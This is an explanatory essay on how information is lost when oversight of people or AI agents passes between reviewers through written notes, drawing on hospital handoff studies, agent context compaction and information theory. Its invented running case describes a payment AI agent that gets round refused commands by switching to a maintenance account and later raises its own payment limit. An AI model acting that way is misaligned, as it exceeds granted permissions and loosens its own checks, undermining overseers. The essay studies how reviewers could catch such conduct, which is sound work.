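# What is lost when oversight passes between reviewers through written notes

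## Why oversight is divided among reviewers who start fresh

Oversight means checking the work or conduct of a person or an AI system in order to approve, correct or stop it. A senior doctor who reviews a junior's treatment plan is doing oversight, and so is an engineer who reads through what an AI agent did overnight. (An AI agent is a language model that acts through software, such as by running commands, editing files or sending payments, often for many steps with no person involved.) The reviewer can be a person or another AI model. Oversight of AI has to catch harmful behaviour before it spreads through training and into use. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) think that the final human judgement is fast becoming the weakest part of this process, because each generation of models produces longer and more complex output.

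One reviewer can rarely do the whole job, so organisations divide it among several, each of whom leaves written notes for the next. A good deal of information can be lost in these handovers.

### A shift change and a full memory

When the night doctor in a hospital emergency department goes home at eight in the morning, the day doctor takes over any patient still waiting for a specialist. This is a handoff, which passes both unfinished work and responsibility for it from one reviewer to the next. In *Association Between Physician Handoffs and Major Adverse Outcomes in the Emergency Department*, Adadja, Mokhtari and colleagues (2026) studied five emergency departments in Québec City. They did not count a handoff if the specialist saw the patient within the first hour of the new shift, because the incoming emergency doctor had not really taken charge. Even so, 50.6% of the 21,136 visits that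 ended in a hospital admission involved at least one handoff, and nearly a third of those involved three or more.

The record is everything the hospital holds on the patient, including the chart, the test results and the nurses' observations. The note is a shorter page that the night doctor writes for the day doctor, who reads it in place of the record, at least at first. Context is anything outside the immediate item that changes how one should judge it. For example, a creatinine level that would alarm a doctor in most patients is ordinary in someone with long-standing kidney disease, and a doctor who looks only at today's blood test can't tell whether the patient has that history.

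A fresh reviewer has seen none of the earlier work and knows only what the last reviewer handed over. A doctor starting a day shift is only partly fresh, because she may have treated the same patient yesterday and can call her colleague or check on the patient herself.

A language model comes closer to starting completely fresh. It can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and a long job fills that window. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes the usual remedy, compaction, in which the model summarises the work so far and continues in a new window containing the summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the model keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, discards redundant tool output, and continues with the summary plus the five files it opened most recently. OpenAI offers developers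 an automatic version, in which the server compacts and prunes the earlier text once it passes a set size.

The copy that continues has all the skills of the old one, but it knows the earlier work only through the summary. Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long running agents* compares this to a software project where engineers work in shifts and each new engineer arrives with no memory of the previous shift.

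How much to hand over is a choice. In *Handoff Debt* (2026), a study of coding agents that take over interrupted tasks, the successor gets the project's files with either no information about their history, a structured note, or the full event history, which is the record in this case. The study's sample note takes about a dozen lines to list which files changed, which test failed last, what the predecessor understood and did, what it was still unsure of, and what to do next.

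### Relay and tree

There are two basic ways to arrange fresh reviewers. One is a relay, in which they work one after another, each continuing from the previous reviewer's note. Each reviewer sees the overall task, the note and any new material, but none of the earlier material.

In a tree, someone splits a question into smaller questions and gives each to a reviewer who sees only that one and may split it again. Whoever asked the questions combines the answers. A reviewer at the bottom sees one small question and the material that came with it, and may not know what the main question is, so they may lack context they need. The person at the top sees the answers but usually none of the work behind them, so evidence may also be lost on the way up.

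Ought, a non-profit research organisation, built two apps in 2018, Relay and Mosaic. Ought's *Foundations* describes how each divided the work. Relay participants each spent ten minutes on a mathematical programming puzzle, using a shared document and a code editor, and then left their notes for the next person. Mosaic participants answered reading-comprehension questions by breaking them into a tree of sub-questions. They saw one workspace at a time, generally for 90 seconds, and could give part of their time budget to the sub-questions they asked. Ought called these trials exploratory.

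Relays and trees are both now common in AI products. Compaction is a relay of copies of one model. Anthropic also describes a tree, in which a lead agent holds the plan and gives sub-agents focused tasks. A sub-agent may process tens of thousands of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and return a summary of 1,000 or 2,000. The two can be combined, since any reviewer in a relay can send questions to a tree. The workers in a tree can also work one after another, and it is still a tree as long as each sees only a single question.

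### Reasons for starting fresh

The simplest reason is that people get tired. Doctors in the British health service may work at most 13 hours a shift, according to *Weekend handover*, so they cannot look after a patient continuously. *Handoffs, safety culture, and practices* links limits on the hours of American doctors in training to less continuity of care and more shift changes. Hospitals have in effect accepted more handoffs so that doctors are less exhausted.

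AI models are limited by their working memory, called the context window. Even a million-token window fills up, as Osmani points out in *Long-running Agents*, and no window that developers have planned could hold a 24-hour run. Quality also drops well before the window is full. Anthropic attributes this partly to the model's architecture, which relates every token to every other, so the number of pairs grows with the square of the text's length. A model that starts fresh with a short note might therefore do better than one with a long context, even when the window still has room.

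It is less clear how long this reason will hold. Anthropic's engineers once added forced restarts because Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks early as it neared its context limit. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* now cites those restarts as an example of how design assumptions can become outdated as models improve.

Volume is another reason to divide oversight. IT Brief Australia reported in March 2026 that OpenAI had run an automatic monitor over its internal coding agents for five months, covering tens of millions of runs, or more than a hundred thousand a day. About 1,000 conversations raised moderate-severity alerts and went to human teams, and many of those came from staff testing the system. No person could have read the rest, and no single model could have held it all in one context window, so at this scale several reviewers have to share the reading.

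The reasons so far treat fresh reviewers as a necessity, but there is also a case for wanting them. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022) distinguishes between judging a system by its outcomes and judging it by its process. Outcomes are often no help, because nobody can wait thirty years to learn whether a policy forecast was right, and a capable system may learn to make the measured outcome look good. The alternative is to check the steps, which works only if each step is short and makes sense on its own. Ought's example is working out whether iron supplements would help a particular person. One step is to determine whether a given study was a randomised trial, and another is to determine whether its participants resembled that person. A fresh reviewer can check either answer without following the whole inquiry.

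Isolating workers also makes their reasoning easier to inspect. Ought (2018) explained in a talk on the project that if each worker has fifteen minutes and sees only one workspace, nothing can build up unseen in anyone's head. Everything that influences the final answer passes through text that an inspector can read. On this view, a reviewer who remembered the whole week would be a drawback, because nobody could inspect the part of the reasoning held in that reviewer's memory.

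The last reason is that developers need examples to train a model to imitate people, and examples of people doing a fifteen-minute task are far easier to collect than examples of a six-month one. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes recording explicit actions in narrow contexts as the only concrete way its researchers know to turn deliberation into training data.

### Iterated amplification and factored cognition

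In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend, the idea began as a proposal about training. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) starts from the problem that developers must be able to tell good work from bad to train a model, but for some tasks no person can. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale", and its examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

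In iterated amplification, a human expert, H, faces a question too hard to answer alone. H asks a series of sub-questions, copies of the current model, X, answer them, and H combines the answers. This team, written Amplify^H(X), produces an answer that X is then trained to give on its own. The improved X becomes the assistant in the next round. At the start, X answers at random and H does all the work. Later, X can answer simple questions, H can answer slightly harder ones with its help, and X learns to answer those too.

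Ought's version of the thought experiment involves no training. You have fifteen minutes to answer a question and can delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself, who also have fifteen minutes each but work so fast that their answers come back at once. If each copy has 100 assistants of its own, there are 10,000 workers at the second level. The question is what such a group could and couldn't do. Ought calls this kind of work factored cognition, in which many people who don't know the big picture each solve a small and mostly independent piece.

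In 2018 this hope had little evidence behind it. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network of 64 points, using a hand-written program instead of a person to split up the problems. The program supplied between 6,000 and 24,000 examples of splitting per problem, where ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. That supports the claim that short steps can be taught with fewer examples, but they say it has no bearing on whether people can split up messy real tasks.

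Training can make use of a small improvement. If ten copies of a model together do 10% better than one copy, the model has something to learn from. Oversight usually needs more than that, because a team of reviewers that is slightly better than one reviewer on average may still approve the one thing it was meant to stop.

### What "self-contained" requires

A tree of sub-tasks works only if each sub-task is self-contained, meaning that a worker who has only the question and its attached material can answer as well as somebody who knows the whole task. The material has to be complete, the worker has to know what would count as a good answer, and the right answer must not depend on what another worker is finding at the same time.

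A textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA gives the example of summarising a book by assigning each chapter to an agent, which passes single pages to sub-agents. None of them needs to understand the entire book. This works for a manual, but in a detective novel, the agent with chapter three has no reason to mention the umbrella in the hall, even though the solution in chapter twenty depends on it. Anthropic warns of the same problem in compaction, where an overly aggressive summary can drop details whose importance appears only later.

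Ought partly addressed this with pointers. A question about why a character crashed the car cannot contain the whole novel, but it can contain a reference to the novel, which the worker opens where needed. This solves the problem of size, but the worker still has to work out where to look. Christiano and colleagues discuss the question of what the largest risks are in a hundred-page design document. They hope that H can split the question, without reading the document, into smaller and smaller questions until each depends only on isolated facts. This seems to be the crux for oversight, because whoever splits the question has to guess in advance which facts belong together.

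### An invented case: five days of payment logs

In a hypothetical case, a company uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent logs every command, and five reviewers take turns checking the logs, one per day. Each reads that day's log and the previous reviewer's note, decides whether the agent may keep running, and writes a note for the next reviewer.

On day one, the payment system rejects two commands because the agent's account lacks permission. The agent resends both from a maintenance account whose password it also has, and they go through. The invoices are genuine, the sums are small, and payment logs are full of refusals and retries, so the first reviewer sees no reason to stop anything.

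On day four the agent uses the same maintenance account to raise its own payment limit. On its own, this entry also looks like routine upkeep, since the account has the right to change limits. A reviewer who knows what happened on day one would see that the agent gets round refusals by switching accounts and has now loosened a restriction on itself. The fourth reviewer can see this only if the three earlier reviewers each kept the two retries in their notes.

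It isn't clear that a tree of reviewers would do better. If five fresh reviewers each read one day's log and are asked whether the agent did anything improper that day, all five may honestly answer no. They could answer a self-contained question such as "Which commands did the agent send under an account other than its own?", but somebody would first have to think of asking it.

The case can go wrong in four ways, which are easy to confuse because the fourth reviewer ends up equally in the dark.

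The simplest is missing facts. The first reviewer leaves the retries out, and nobody later in the week knows that they happened.

When evidence is missing, the first reviewer has considered the retries but writes only "account use normal". The next reviewer sees that conclusion but not the two commands it was based on or any doubt the first reviewer had.

A requirement can lose its binding status when reviewers pass it on in notes. Suppose a suspicious first reviewer writes that the agent must not use the maintenance account until the finance department confirms that it may. The second reviewer passes this on as "finance to confirm account use". The note still mentions the confirmation but no longer forbids anything, and the agent carries on. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes this loss in handoffs between AI agents, with the example of a missing security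 approval that is reduced to a formality before it reaches the agent that acts.

Repeated summarising can lose information even when no single note is bad. The first reviewer writes that the agent retried two refused payments under the maintenance account. The second, working from that note rather than the log, writes "two refused payments, since resolved". The third shortens this to "minor payment errors early in the week", and the fourth reviewer reads that version on the morning the limit goes up.

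## When a written note is enough

A note is sufficient for a given question if a reviewer can answer that question as well from the note as from the record. Such a note can be far shorter than the record. For example, one line is enough to tell the day doctor whether a patient has already had the morning antibiotic. The same line would not help a doctor work out why the patient is confused, so whether a note is sufficient depends on the question.

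Ronald Fisher introduced an exact version of this idea to statistics in 1920. In this version, the record is data X, produced by a process with some unknown quantity θ, such as the rate at which an agent does suspicious things. A statistic is anything one can compute from X, such as a count or an average. A statistic is sufficient for θ if, once you know its value, the remaining details of X have the same probabilities whatever θ is. A reader can do without those details because they can't help distinguish one value of θ from another. The definition assumes that the reader has the right model of how the data arose and cares only about θ.

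### Ten log entries

Suppose a reviewer checks ten entries from the payment agent's log and marks each one suspicious or clean. She knows the agent's long-run rate of suspicious entries is either 40%, in which case somebody should stop it, or 10%, which is normal for this system. Before looking, she thinks the two rates are equally likely, and she assumes the entries are independent. Three of the ten turn out to be suspicious.

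A suspicious entry is four times as likely at the 40% rate as at the 10% rate, so each one multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 4. A clean entry has a probability of 0.6 at the higher rate and 0.9 at the lower, so each one multiplies the odds by 2/3. Together, three suspicious entries and seven clean ones multiply the odds by 4³ × (2/3)⁷, or about 3.75, which is the likelihood ratio. If the odds start even, the probability of the higher rate becomes 3.75/4.75, or 79%.

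The answer is the same for any log with three suspicious entries in ten, whatever their order, so the note "3 of 10 suspicious" is enough for this question.

If she instead writes "fewer than half were suspicious", which is also true, the next reviewer has to allow for every result from zero to four. A result in that range occurs 63.3% of the time at the higher rate and 99.8% of the time at the lower one. The ratio is about 0.63, which puts the probability of the higher rate at 39%. The next reviewer now thinks the agent is probably normal, the opposite of what the more precise note suggested, even though nobody has written anything false or made a mistake in reasoning.

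The problem is where she drew the line, not the note's brevity. Over many such logs, a reviewer who sees the exact count and picks the likelier rate is wrong about 12% of the time. A reviewer who sees only "fewer than half" or "half or more" is wrong about 32% of the time. A note that reads "three or more" or "fewer than three" is just as short and brings the error back down to 12%, because three is the count at which the likelier rate changes.

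Even that note is enough only if no one will review the matter further. If a colleague is going to check ten more entries tomorrow, "three or more" gives her odds of nearly 12 to 1, whereas an exact count would have given her 3.75 to 1 for three or about 22 to 1 for four. Without the exact count, she can't tell how much clean evidence it should take to change her mind.

The exact count can't show whether the suspicious entries all came from one account, because three entries from the maintenance account and three from three different accounts produce the same note. The count can also be insufficient for the original question if the entries aren't independent. If one refused payment sets off two automatic retries and the reviewer flags all three, the three marks may represent a single event. Their order would have been a clue, but a note that gives only the count leaves it out.

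### The data-processing inequality

Once a note has lost something, rewriting it does not bring it back. The data-processing inequality is the exact form of this. It uses mutual information, written I(A;B), which is the amount by which knowing B reduces uncertainty about A on average. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question at even odds. If one reviewer writes note N1 from record X, and another writes N2 from N1 alone, then

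I(X;N2) ≤ I(X;N1).

The same holds for any fact Y that the record bears on: I(Y;N2) ≤ I(Y;N1) ≤ I(Y;X). A note sufficient for Y keeps all of I(Y;X).

In the log example, identifying the true rate takes one bit of information. The ten entries supply about 0.59 bits on average, and so does the exact count. A note that records only whether the count was under half supplies about 0.21 bits, and reviewers who have only that note cannot recover more by rewriting it.

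The inequality assumes that the second note depends on the record only through N1. Its writer may reason brilliantly or choose words at random, but must have no other source of knowledge about what happened. *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017), an introduction to the field, describes this condition as having no additional information sources. If the second reviewer opens the log or phones the first reviewer, the inequality no longer sets any limit. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) derives both results for language models that exchange messages over several rounds. Information about the original evidence cannot increase while the models see only messages, but it can increase when a later step has direct access to the evidence.

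In most relays, reviewers can learn more about some things while losing information about others. Each reviewer in the payment case reads a new day's log, so the reviewers can learn more about the agent in general through the week. But their knowledge of day one can only shrink unless a later log refers back to it or someone goes back to check.

The inequality also holds only on average. If the agent's true rate was 10%, the reader of the vague note ended up closer to the truth than the reader of the exact one, but only by luck, which a reviewer can't plan on.

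### When the question comes after the note

The writer of a note usually finishes it before anyone asks the question it must answer. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) measure how much longer this makes the message. In their lookup task, one AI agent holds a manual with K yes-or-no service decisions, and another knows which error code has come up. If the second agent sends the code first, the exchange takes log₂K bits for the code and one bit for the answer. If the manual's holder has to write without knowing the code, the message needs about K bits to be reliable. For a manual with 64 entries, the exchange takes 7 bits and the message written in advance takes about 64.

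Chu and Shen limited messages to 64 tokens and used manuals of 16 or 64 entries. Two Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly when the code came first. When a fixed rule sent whatever rows were available without knowing the code, the score was 74 out of 100. Packing the whole table into a compact encoding that fitted the limit closed the gap. So better encoding can solve the problem if the possible questions form a short, known list, but there is no such list for a hospital chart or a week of agent logs.

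Accurate answers don't solve the problem either. In another of their examples, one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Each is asked for the probability that the two match. Both correctly answer 50%, whichever type they have seen, so combining their answers doesn't reveal whether the types match. Exchanging the types would have settled it. In a fuller version with real specifications to compare, pooling the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while forwarding the specifications gave it in all 60.

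Sometimes a bare probability is enough. Chu and Shen also had three agents each read an unreliable sensor on the same machine. The sensors' errors were independent, and properly combining the agents' probabilities gave exactly the same answer as the raw readings would have. Likewise, "79% for the higher rate, starting from even odds" would be enough for a colleague who only wanted to add more independent entries to the same calculation.

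Writing a note to answer the most common question can mean that a rarer one takes many more checks to answer. *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026) proves this with an example, shown here with specific numbers. An agent inspects ten resources, each either free or busy, and one backup, which is in one of 1,024 possible places. Its note can hold ten bits, enough to record either the state of the ten resources or the location of the backup. Most later requests are for one of the ten, so a planner that must answer without checking anything does best with a note about those. But when a request is for the backup, finding it can take up to 1,023 checks, one place at a time. If the note gives the backup's location instead, no request needs more than one check, though a planner that couldn't check anything would get about half of the common requests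 wrong.

The difference largely disappears if the planner can easily reread everything at once. Otherwise, the note that is most useful for today's decision may be a poor guide for later ones. The first reviewer of the payment agent faced this problem, because nobody had a reason to ask about the two retries until day four.

### Chains with a small fixed memory

Suppose everyone knows the question in advance and the only difficulty is the size of the note. Starting in the late 1960s, the information theorists Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman worked out how well a reviewer with a tiny memory can do. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) surveys the work that followed.

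Imagine an endless log. Each reviewer reads one new entry and the previous note, then writes a note that can take only S different values. All of them follow the same rule. (One forgetful reviewer who reads the whole log with S memory states is mathematically the same thing.) With the full record, the chance of picking the wrong rate would fall to zero as entries piled up. With S values it can't fall below

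1 / (γ^((S−1)/2) + 1),

where γ is the largest likelihood ratio that a single entry can have, divided by the smallest. For rates of 40% and 10%, that is 4 divided by 2/3, or 6. A note with two possible values leaves an error of at least 29%, however long the log is. Three values bring the floor down to 14%, four to 6% and eight to about 0.2%.

The proof compares how often the chain settles on each value in the long run at the two rates. The values are ordered from the one that most favours 10% to the one that most favours 40%. Each move between values is caused by a single entry, and no entry is decisive, so the ratio of the two frequencies can grow by at most a factor of γ between neighbours and γ^(S−1) across the whole range. Because this bound is finite, even the most damning note must sometimes appear when the agent is innocent. The square root in the formula comes from splitting the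 unavoidable error equally between false alarms and misses.

Hellman and Cover also found a rule that comes as close to this floor as one likes. The note moves up one value after a suspicious entry and down one after a clean entry. Once it reaches either end, however, contrary evidence moves it back only with a small probability, decided by a weighted coin. With very little memory, then, the best policy is to rarely leave an extreme once you have reached it. For any fixed number of values, there are problems where every rule without randomness is nearly as bad as guessing, while the rule with the coin is almost perfect.

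The floor disappears if reviewers know their place in the line and can change their rule to suit it. Cover showed that four values are then enough to drive the error to zero, and Koplowitz reduced this to three. In Cover's method, reviewers go through the log in blocks, watching for an unbroken run of suspicious entries in one block and of clean entries in the next. They change the guess only if a run lasts for the entire block. The four values record two yes-or-no facts: the current guess, and whether the current run is still unbroken. The blocks slowly get longer, and at the right pace, runs that favour the wrong answer eventually stop happening while runs that favour the right one keep occurring forever.

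Berg and colleagues object that knowing one's place in line is itself a kind of memory, and that it grows without limit on an endless log. The objection is mathematically fair, but it seems less serious in a real relay, because people number and date their notes anyway, and twenty bits are enough to number a million entries.

A related line of work treats the reviewers as detectors in series. Each has some independent evidence of its own and passes on a single yes-or-no verdict. Drakopoulos, Ozdaglar and Tsitsiklis (2012), in *On Learning with Finite Memory*, show that the answer depends on how strong one piece of evidence can be:

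| Strength of a single piece of evidence | Verdicts each reviewer sees | Can the error go to zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited | The last one | No, under any rules |
| Limited | The last two or more | Yes, with specially designed rules |
| Unlimited | The last one | Yes |

The "yes" for two verdicts means that the chance that a reviewer far down the line is wrong goes to zero. With limited evidence, the chain still can't be guaranteed to settle on the truth for good, however many recent verdicts each reviewer sees. A designer also has to set the reviewers' rules. If each reviewer instead gives the verdict most likely to be right, the chance of error stays above zero, and Drakopoulos and colleagues prove that this holds even when reviewers also care about the accuracy of those who come after them. A closely related failure in economics is the information cascade, in which people copy earlier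 decisions and ignore their own evidence.

Real chains are finite, so it also matters how fast the error falls. When every detector reports directly to one decision-maker, the error falls exponentially, so doubling the number of detectors roughly squares a small error rate. The error always falls more slowly in a line, according to *Bayesian Design of Tandem Networks for Distributed Detection With Multi-bit Sensor Decisions* (2014), although a line of two does at least as well as direct reporting. *Error Probability Bounds for Binary Relay Trees with Crummy Sensors* (2011) shows that in trees that merge reports two at a time, the exponent grows with the square root of the number of detectors, so it takes about four times as many to square the error. A tree with a fixed number of levels keeps the exponential rate, as *Data Fusion Trees for Detection* (2008) proves. These results favour wide,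 shallow trees over long relays, but only for independent evidence on one shared question. The connector example doesn't meet that condition, and a wider tree would not have helped there.

These theorems assume that the reviewers know the two possible rates. *Memory Constrained Adversarial Hypothesis Testing* (2026) relaxes this assumption by letting an adversary choose the distributions from known sets, which is closer to overseeing an agent that might be hiding something. Its rule needs at most one extra memory value to match the best possible error.

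This is fairly encouraging for a yes-or-no question fixed in advance. Eight possible notes, or three bits, lower the floor to a fifth of a percent, and an ordinary note has room for thousands of bits. So when the writer knows what the reader will want to decide, a real note is unlikely to fail just because it is too short.

### When a summary beats the record

Real reviewers are not ideal reasoners. A tired doctor, or a model with a nearly full context, may do better with a good half-page note than with the whole record. This may make the inequality seem wrong, or at least irrelevant.

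Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give the standard argument for preferring the record to a note. Someone who has the record could always write the note, set the record aside, and answer from the note alone, so the best possible answer from the record is at least as good as the best possible answer from the note. This argument covers only the best possible use of each, and it doesn't guarantee that an actual reader will do as well with the record as with the note.

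Their experiments fit this. They tested four models on questions that require several linked facts, comparing a single model with a chain that split the same amount of reasoning and passed messages along. With 1,000 tokens for reasoning, the single model averaged 41.8% correct and the chain 37.9%. They then damaged the text for one of the models. With 30% of the words replaced at random, the single model was still better, but at 70% the chain was clearly ahead. When they deleted words or added irrelevant sentences instead, the single model generally kept its lead. *PACE* (2026) gives two conditions for using the inequality in comparisons like this one: both sides get the same total amount of reasoning, and the single model does not get worse as its context grows.

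Random damage only roughly approximates an overloaded reader. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, tested overload directly. They had gpt-oss-20b, a small open model, keep the running balance of a ledger, with each transaction buried in about 400 tokens of administrative text. Some transactions reversed or released earlier ones and identified them only by number, so the model had to know amounts from up to twelve steps back. They compared a single agent that kept the whole history with a series of agents, where a fresh agent took over every five transactions with a note from the previous agent.

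| Transactions | Final balance correct, full history | Final balance correct, fresh agents with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

The single agent's failure rate per step explains most of this. It was 2.7% while the context held under 2,000 tokens and 71% once it held more than 36,000. In a separate comparison, agents continued the same ledgers from either the full history or a note. Excluding percentage fees, which go wrong whenever an earlier balance was wrong, they failed on 5.2% of steps with the full history, 3.2% with the shortest notes and 1.8% with the longest.

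The objection is right about actual readers, but there is no contradiction. Ao and colleagues split a planner's chance of error into two parts, the lowest chance anyone could achieve with the information it holds and an excess from using that information badly. Replacing the record with a note can never lower the first part, but it can lower the excess. If the excess falls by more than the lost information raises the first part, the reader does better. The ledger's history contained everything in the notes, but the model was bad at using it.

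*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines usable information as what a reader with limited computing power can extract. By this definition, processing can create information. Someone with ten seconds can extract almost no information about the balance from a thousand unsummed transactions, but can read it straight from a note that gives the total. Under Shannon's definition, which the data processing inequality uses, the transactions already contained all the information about the total.

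The ledger result depends heavily on what Anchan and Sen told the agents to write. Each note had to include the balance, every open hold, and the number and amount of the last twelve transactions. No reversal reached back further than twelve steps, so this was everything a later agent could need. Anchan and Sen could specify a sufficient note in advance because they had designed the task. A reviewer of real agent logs can't know in advance how far back the next important connection will reach. Anchan and Sen also expect that, as models get better at using long contexts, handoffs will help only on longer tasks.

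Poor reading and missing information also differ in that more reasoning can correct a misreading but can't recover an entry the note leaves out. Chu and Shen gave a Qwen model a complete table of 1,024 entries, and it answered only 22 of 25 questions correctly. With the same messages and eight times the reasoning allowance, it answered all 25.

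## Facts left out of notes and how they are counted

It is hard to tell how often a note lacks something the next reviewer needs, because every note leaves out most of the record and usually should.

An omission is a fact in the record that the next reviewer needs but the note leaves out. Suppose the payment agent's log for day one holds 300 commands. Leaving the 298 routine ones out of the first reviewer's note is harmless compression, but leaving out the two that the agent resent from the maintenance account is an omission. If the note says that the payment system refused nothing all day, that is a false statement, and a colleague with access to the log could catch it by checking the sentence. She can't catch an omission this way because there is no sentence to check. The two errors can still have the same effect, since a doctor who reads a note that doesn't mention allergies may well conclude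 that the patient has none.

Most of what a good note-writer leaves out is harmless. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to compare each of the 2.9 million sentences in the notes from 5,000 hospital stays with the doctor's discharge summary for that stay. The summaries directly stated the content of 5.9% of the sentences. Another 30.5% supported something in the summary but added a detail that it lacked, and 63.5% had no connection with it. A measure of how much of the record survived would therefore score these summaries very low, even though leaving out most of the record is part of the doctor's job.

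Lin and colleagues ask whether each sentence belongs in the summary and whether the summary covers it. People disagree about the second question as well as the first. When two doctors independently judged 300 sentences for coverage, their agreement was 0.65 on Cohen's kappa, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Researchers count omissions in four main ways. They can list facts in advance and check which ones reach the receiver, compare the note with the record, ask the receiver what they learned from the note, or trace later problems back to it. The counts differ a lot, partly because of the method used.

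### Twelve invented patients

The clearest counts come from experiments where the researchers wrote the facts themselves. In *An Experimental Comparison of Handover Methods* (2007), Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues invented 12 patients with 20 facts each, 240 in all. Five doctors passed on these facts in five successive handoffs, using three methods.

| Method | Facts left after five handoffs |
|---|---|
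| Speech alone | 2.5% (about 6 of 240) |
| Speech, with the receiver taking notes | 85.5% (about 205) |
| Speech, with a printed sheet of all the facts | 99% (about 238) |

The doctors lost important facts as often as minor ones, so they were not giving up small details to protect the big ones.

With note-taking, 92% of the facts survived the first handoff. If every handoff had kept 92% of the facts it started with, only 66% (0.92⁵) would have remained after the fifth. Since 85.5% remained, the four later handoffs must have kept about 98% each, on average. They probably lost less because the doctors were copying. The first note-taker had to write at the speed of speech. After that, each doctor could read from notes instead of relying on memory, and the next could write down much the same words. The facts that were hardest to catch had also already been lost. The loss at one handoff is therefore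 a poor guide to the loss after five, at least when people copy notes instead of rewriting them.

The printed sheet is slightly different because it contained every fact. It was in effect the record itself, and the doctors only had to pass it on.

Pothier and colleagues ran an earlier pilot with nurses in 2005, also with 12 fictional patients and five handoffs. AHRQ (2008), the US agency for healthcare quality research, gives the results in a handbook for nurses. The nurses preserved 96% to 100% of the facts with a printed sheet, 31% to 58% with note-taking, and 0% to 26% with speech alone. They introduced incorrect facts only when they used speech alone.

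The nurses who took notes did far worse than the doctors who did, although their tasks were nearly the same. It isn't clear whether this reflects the profession, the invented patients or the small number of participants. The ranking of the three methods seems more reliable than any of the percentages. The participants also couldn't look at a patient, which would recover some of the lost information in a real hospital.

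A fixed list is harder to apply to real conversations. Ilan, LeBaron and colleagues (2012), in *Handover patterns*, filmed experienced intensive-care doctors and checked 40 of their handoffs against three standard lists of what a medical report should include. One list calls for a recommendation, which 22 of the handoffs lacked, and half of the 40 had nothing on the patient's past medical history. But the two people who coded the transcripts often disagreed about what the handoffs contained. One coder found no plan for the patient in 3 handoffs, while the other found none in 17.

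An empty item on a list isn't always an omission, because the doctor may have had nothing to recommend. Lists can also miss real omissions, which is worse for oversight. They only cover facts their authors thought of, and no standard list would have included two payments resent from a maintenance account.

### Recordings from the ward

In the spring of 2006, Horwitz and colleagues recorded 88 sessions in which junior doctors at an American teaching hospital handed over 503 patients, and collected complete written sheets for 50 of the sessions. The doctors spent a median of 35 seconds on each patient. They described the patient's current condition in half of the spoken handovers and 38% of the written ones. Even counting speech and writing together, only 62% of patients got a description of their condition, their stay so far and whether there was anything to do overnight.

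Lack of time doesn't fully explain this. One doctor covered all of it in 42 seconds, along with the patient's diagnosis, medical history and medications.

The receiver can ask about facts missing from the note, but in 59% of the sign-outs the receiver asked nothing. Night doctors, who belonged to no day team and knew the least about the patients, asked about half as many questions per patient as doctors taking over their own team's patients.

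Because the day teams left before the night doctors arrived, an on-call doctor took over the patients in the evening and handed them to the night doctors a few hours later. The researchers could therefore compare recordings of both sign-outs for the same patient. Important information was missing or distorted in 46 of 211 second sign-outs (22%), and the night doctors rarely noticed unless the patient came to harm.

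In one case, a doctor handing over a patient with alcoholism told the night doctor to feel free to treat the patient's anxiety as withdrawal if it seemed more like that. The written sheet left out the patient's drinking and described a sedative he had received as treatment for a panic attack. Nobody was assigned to check for withdrawal, and the patient suddenly got worse after several hours without treatment.

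The study took place in one hospital. Several doctors thought the tape recorder had made them more thorough than usual, so ordinary sign-outs may be worse. But receivers can ask many more questions than these junior doctors did. In the intensive-care unit that Ilan and colleagues studied, receivers asked questions about 38 of the 40 patients. Those doctors were senior, spent about three minutes on each patient and were often taking over for a week.

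A recording of a handoff captures only what people said, so somebody has to check the records to find out what they should have mentioned. In a nursing study that HealthManagement (2013) describes, an experienced nurse read the previous 48 hours of records for the patients in 77 handoffs, and the researchers identified 263 active medical problems. In the handoffs, nurses never mentioned a third of these problems and presented only a quarter adequately.

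Comparing a handoff with the patient's record catches facts specific to that patient, which a standard list would miss, but the record can also be incomplete. In an example from AHRQ, a nurse gives a patient morphine and forgets to enter it in the chart. The error is discovered only because the colleague taking over asks why the patient has had no pain relief. A researcher comparing the handoff with the chart would not have noticed that the morphine was missing.

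### What the receiver thinks came across

*Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication* (Chang, Arora and colleagues, 2010) reports 52 interviews about 72 patients at a children's hospital in Chicago. The researchers asked the departing junior doctor what the arriving one would name as the important information about each patient, then separately asked the arriving doctor what it had been. The most important item failed to get across 60% of the time, even though the sender believed that it had. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons for 60% of items.

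Handoff conditions were good by the standards of the time. UChicago Medicine's *Communication often fumbled during patient hand-offs in hospital* (2010) describes a dedicated room and supervision by more experienced doctors. Both sides rated their handoffs highly. Chang and colleagues attribute this to the fact that speakers generally overestimate how much the listener has understood, because they know the whole story themselves.

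The 60% figure measures failures to convey what the sender thought mattered, so it isn't strictly an omission rate. The doctors had the written handoff in front of them during the interviews, so an item that "failed" may have been on the page. Such a failure can be just as bad as an omission for someone who has to act on the note, because a fact in the middle of a list doesn't help a reader who doesn't know it is the one to worry about.

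The type of information also mattered. Tasks got across 65% of the time and advice about what might happen next 69%, but plain knowledge about the patient only 38%. This is discouraging for the payment case, because the two retries are also plain knowledge, something the agent did with no task attached.

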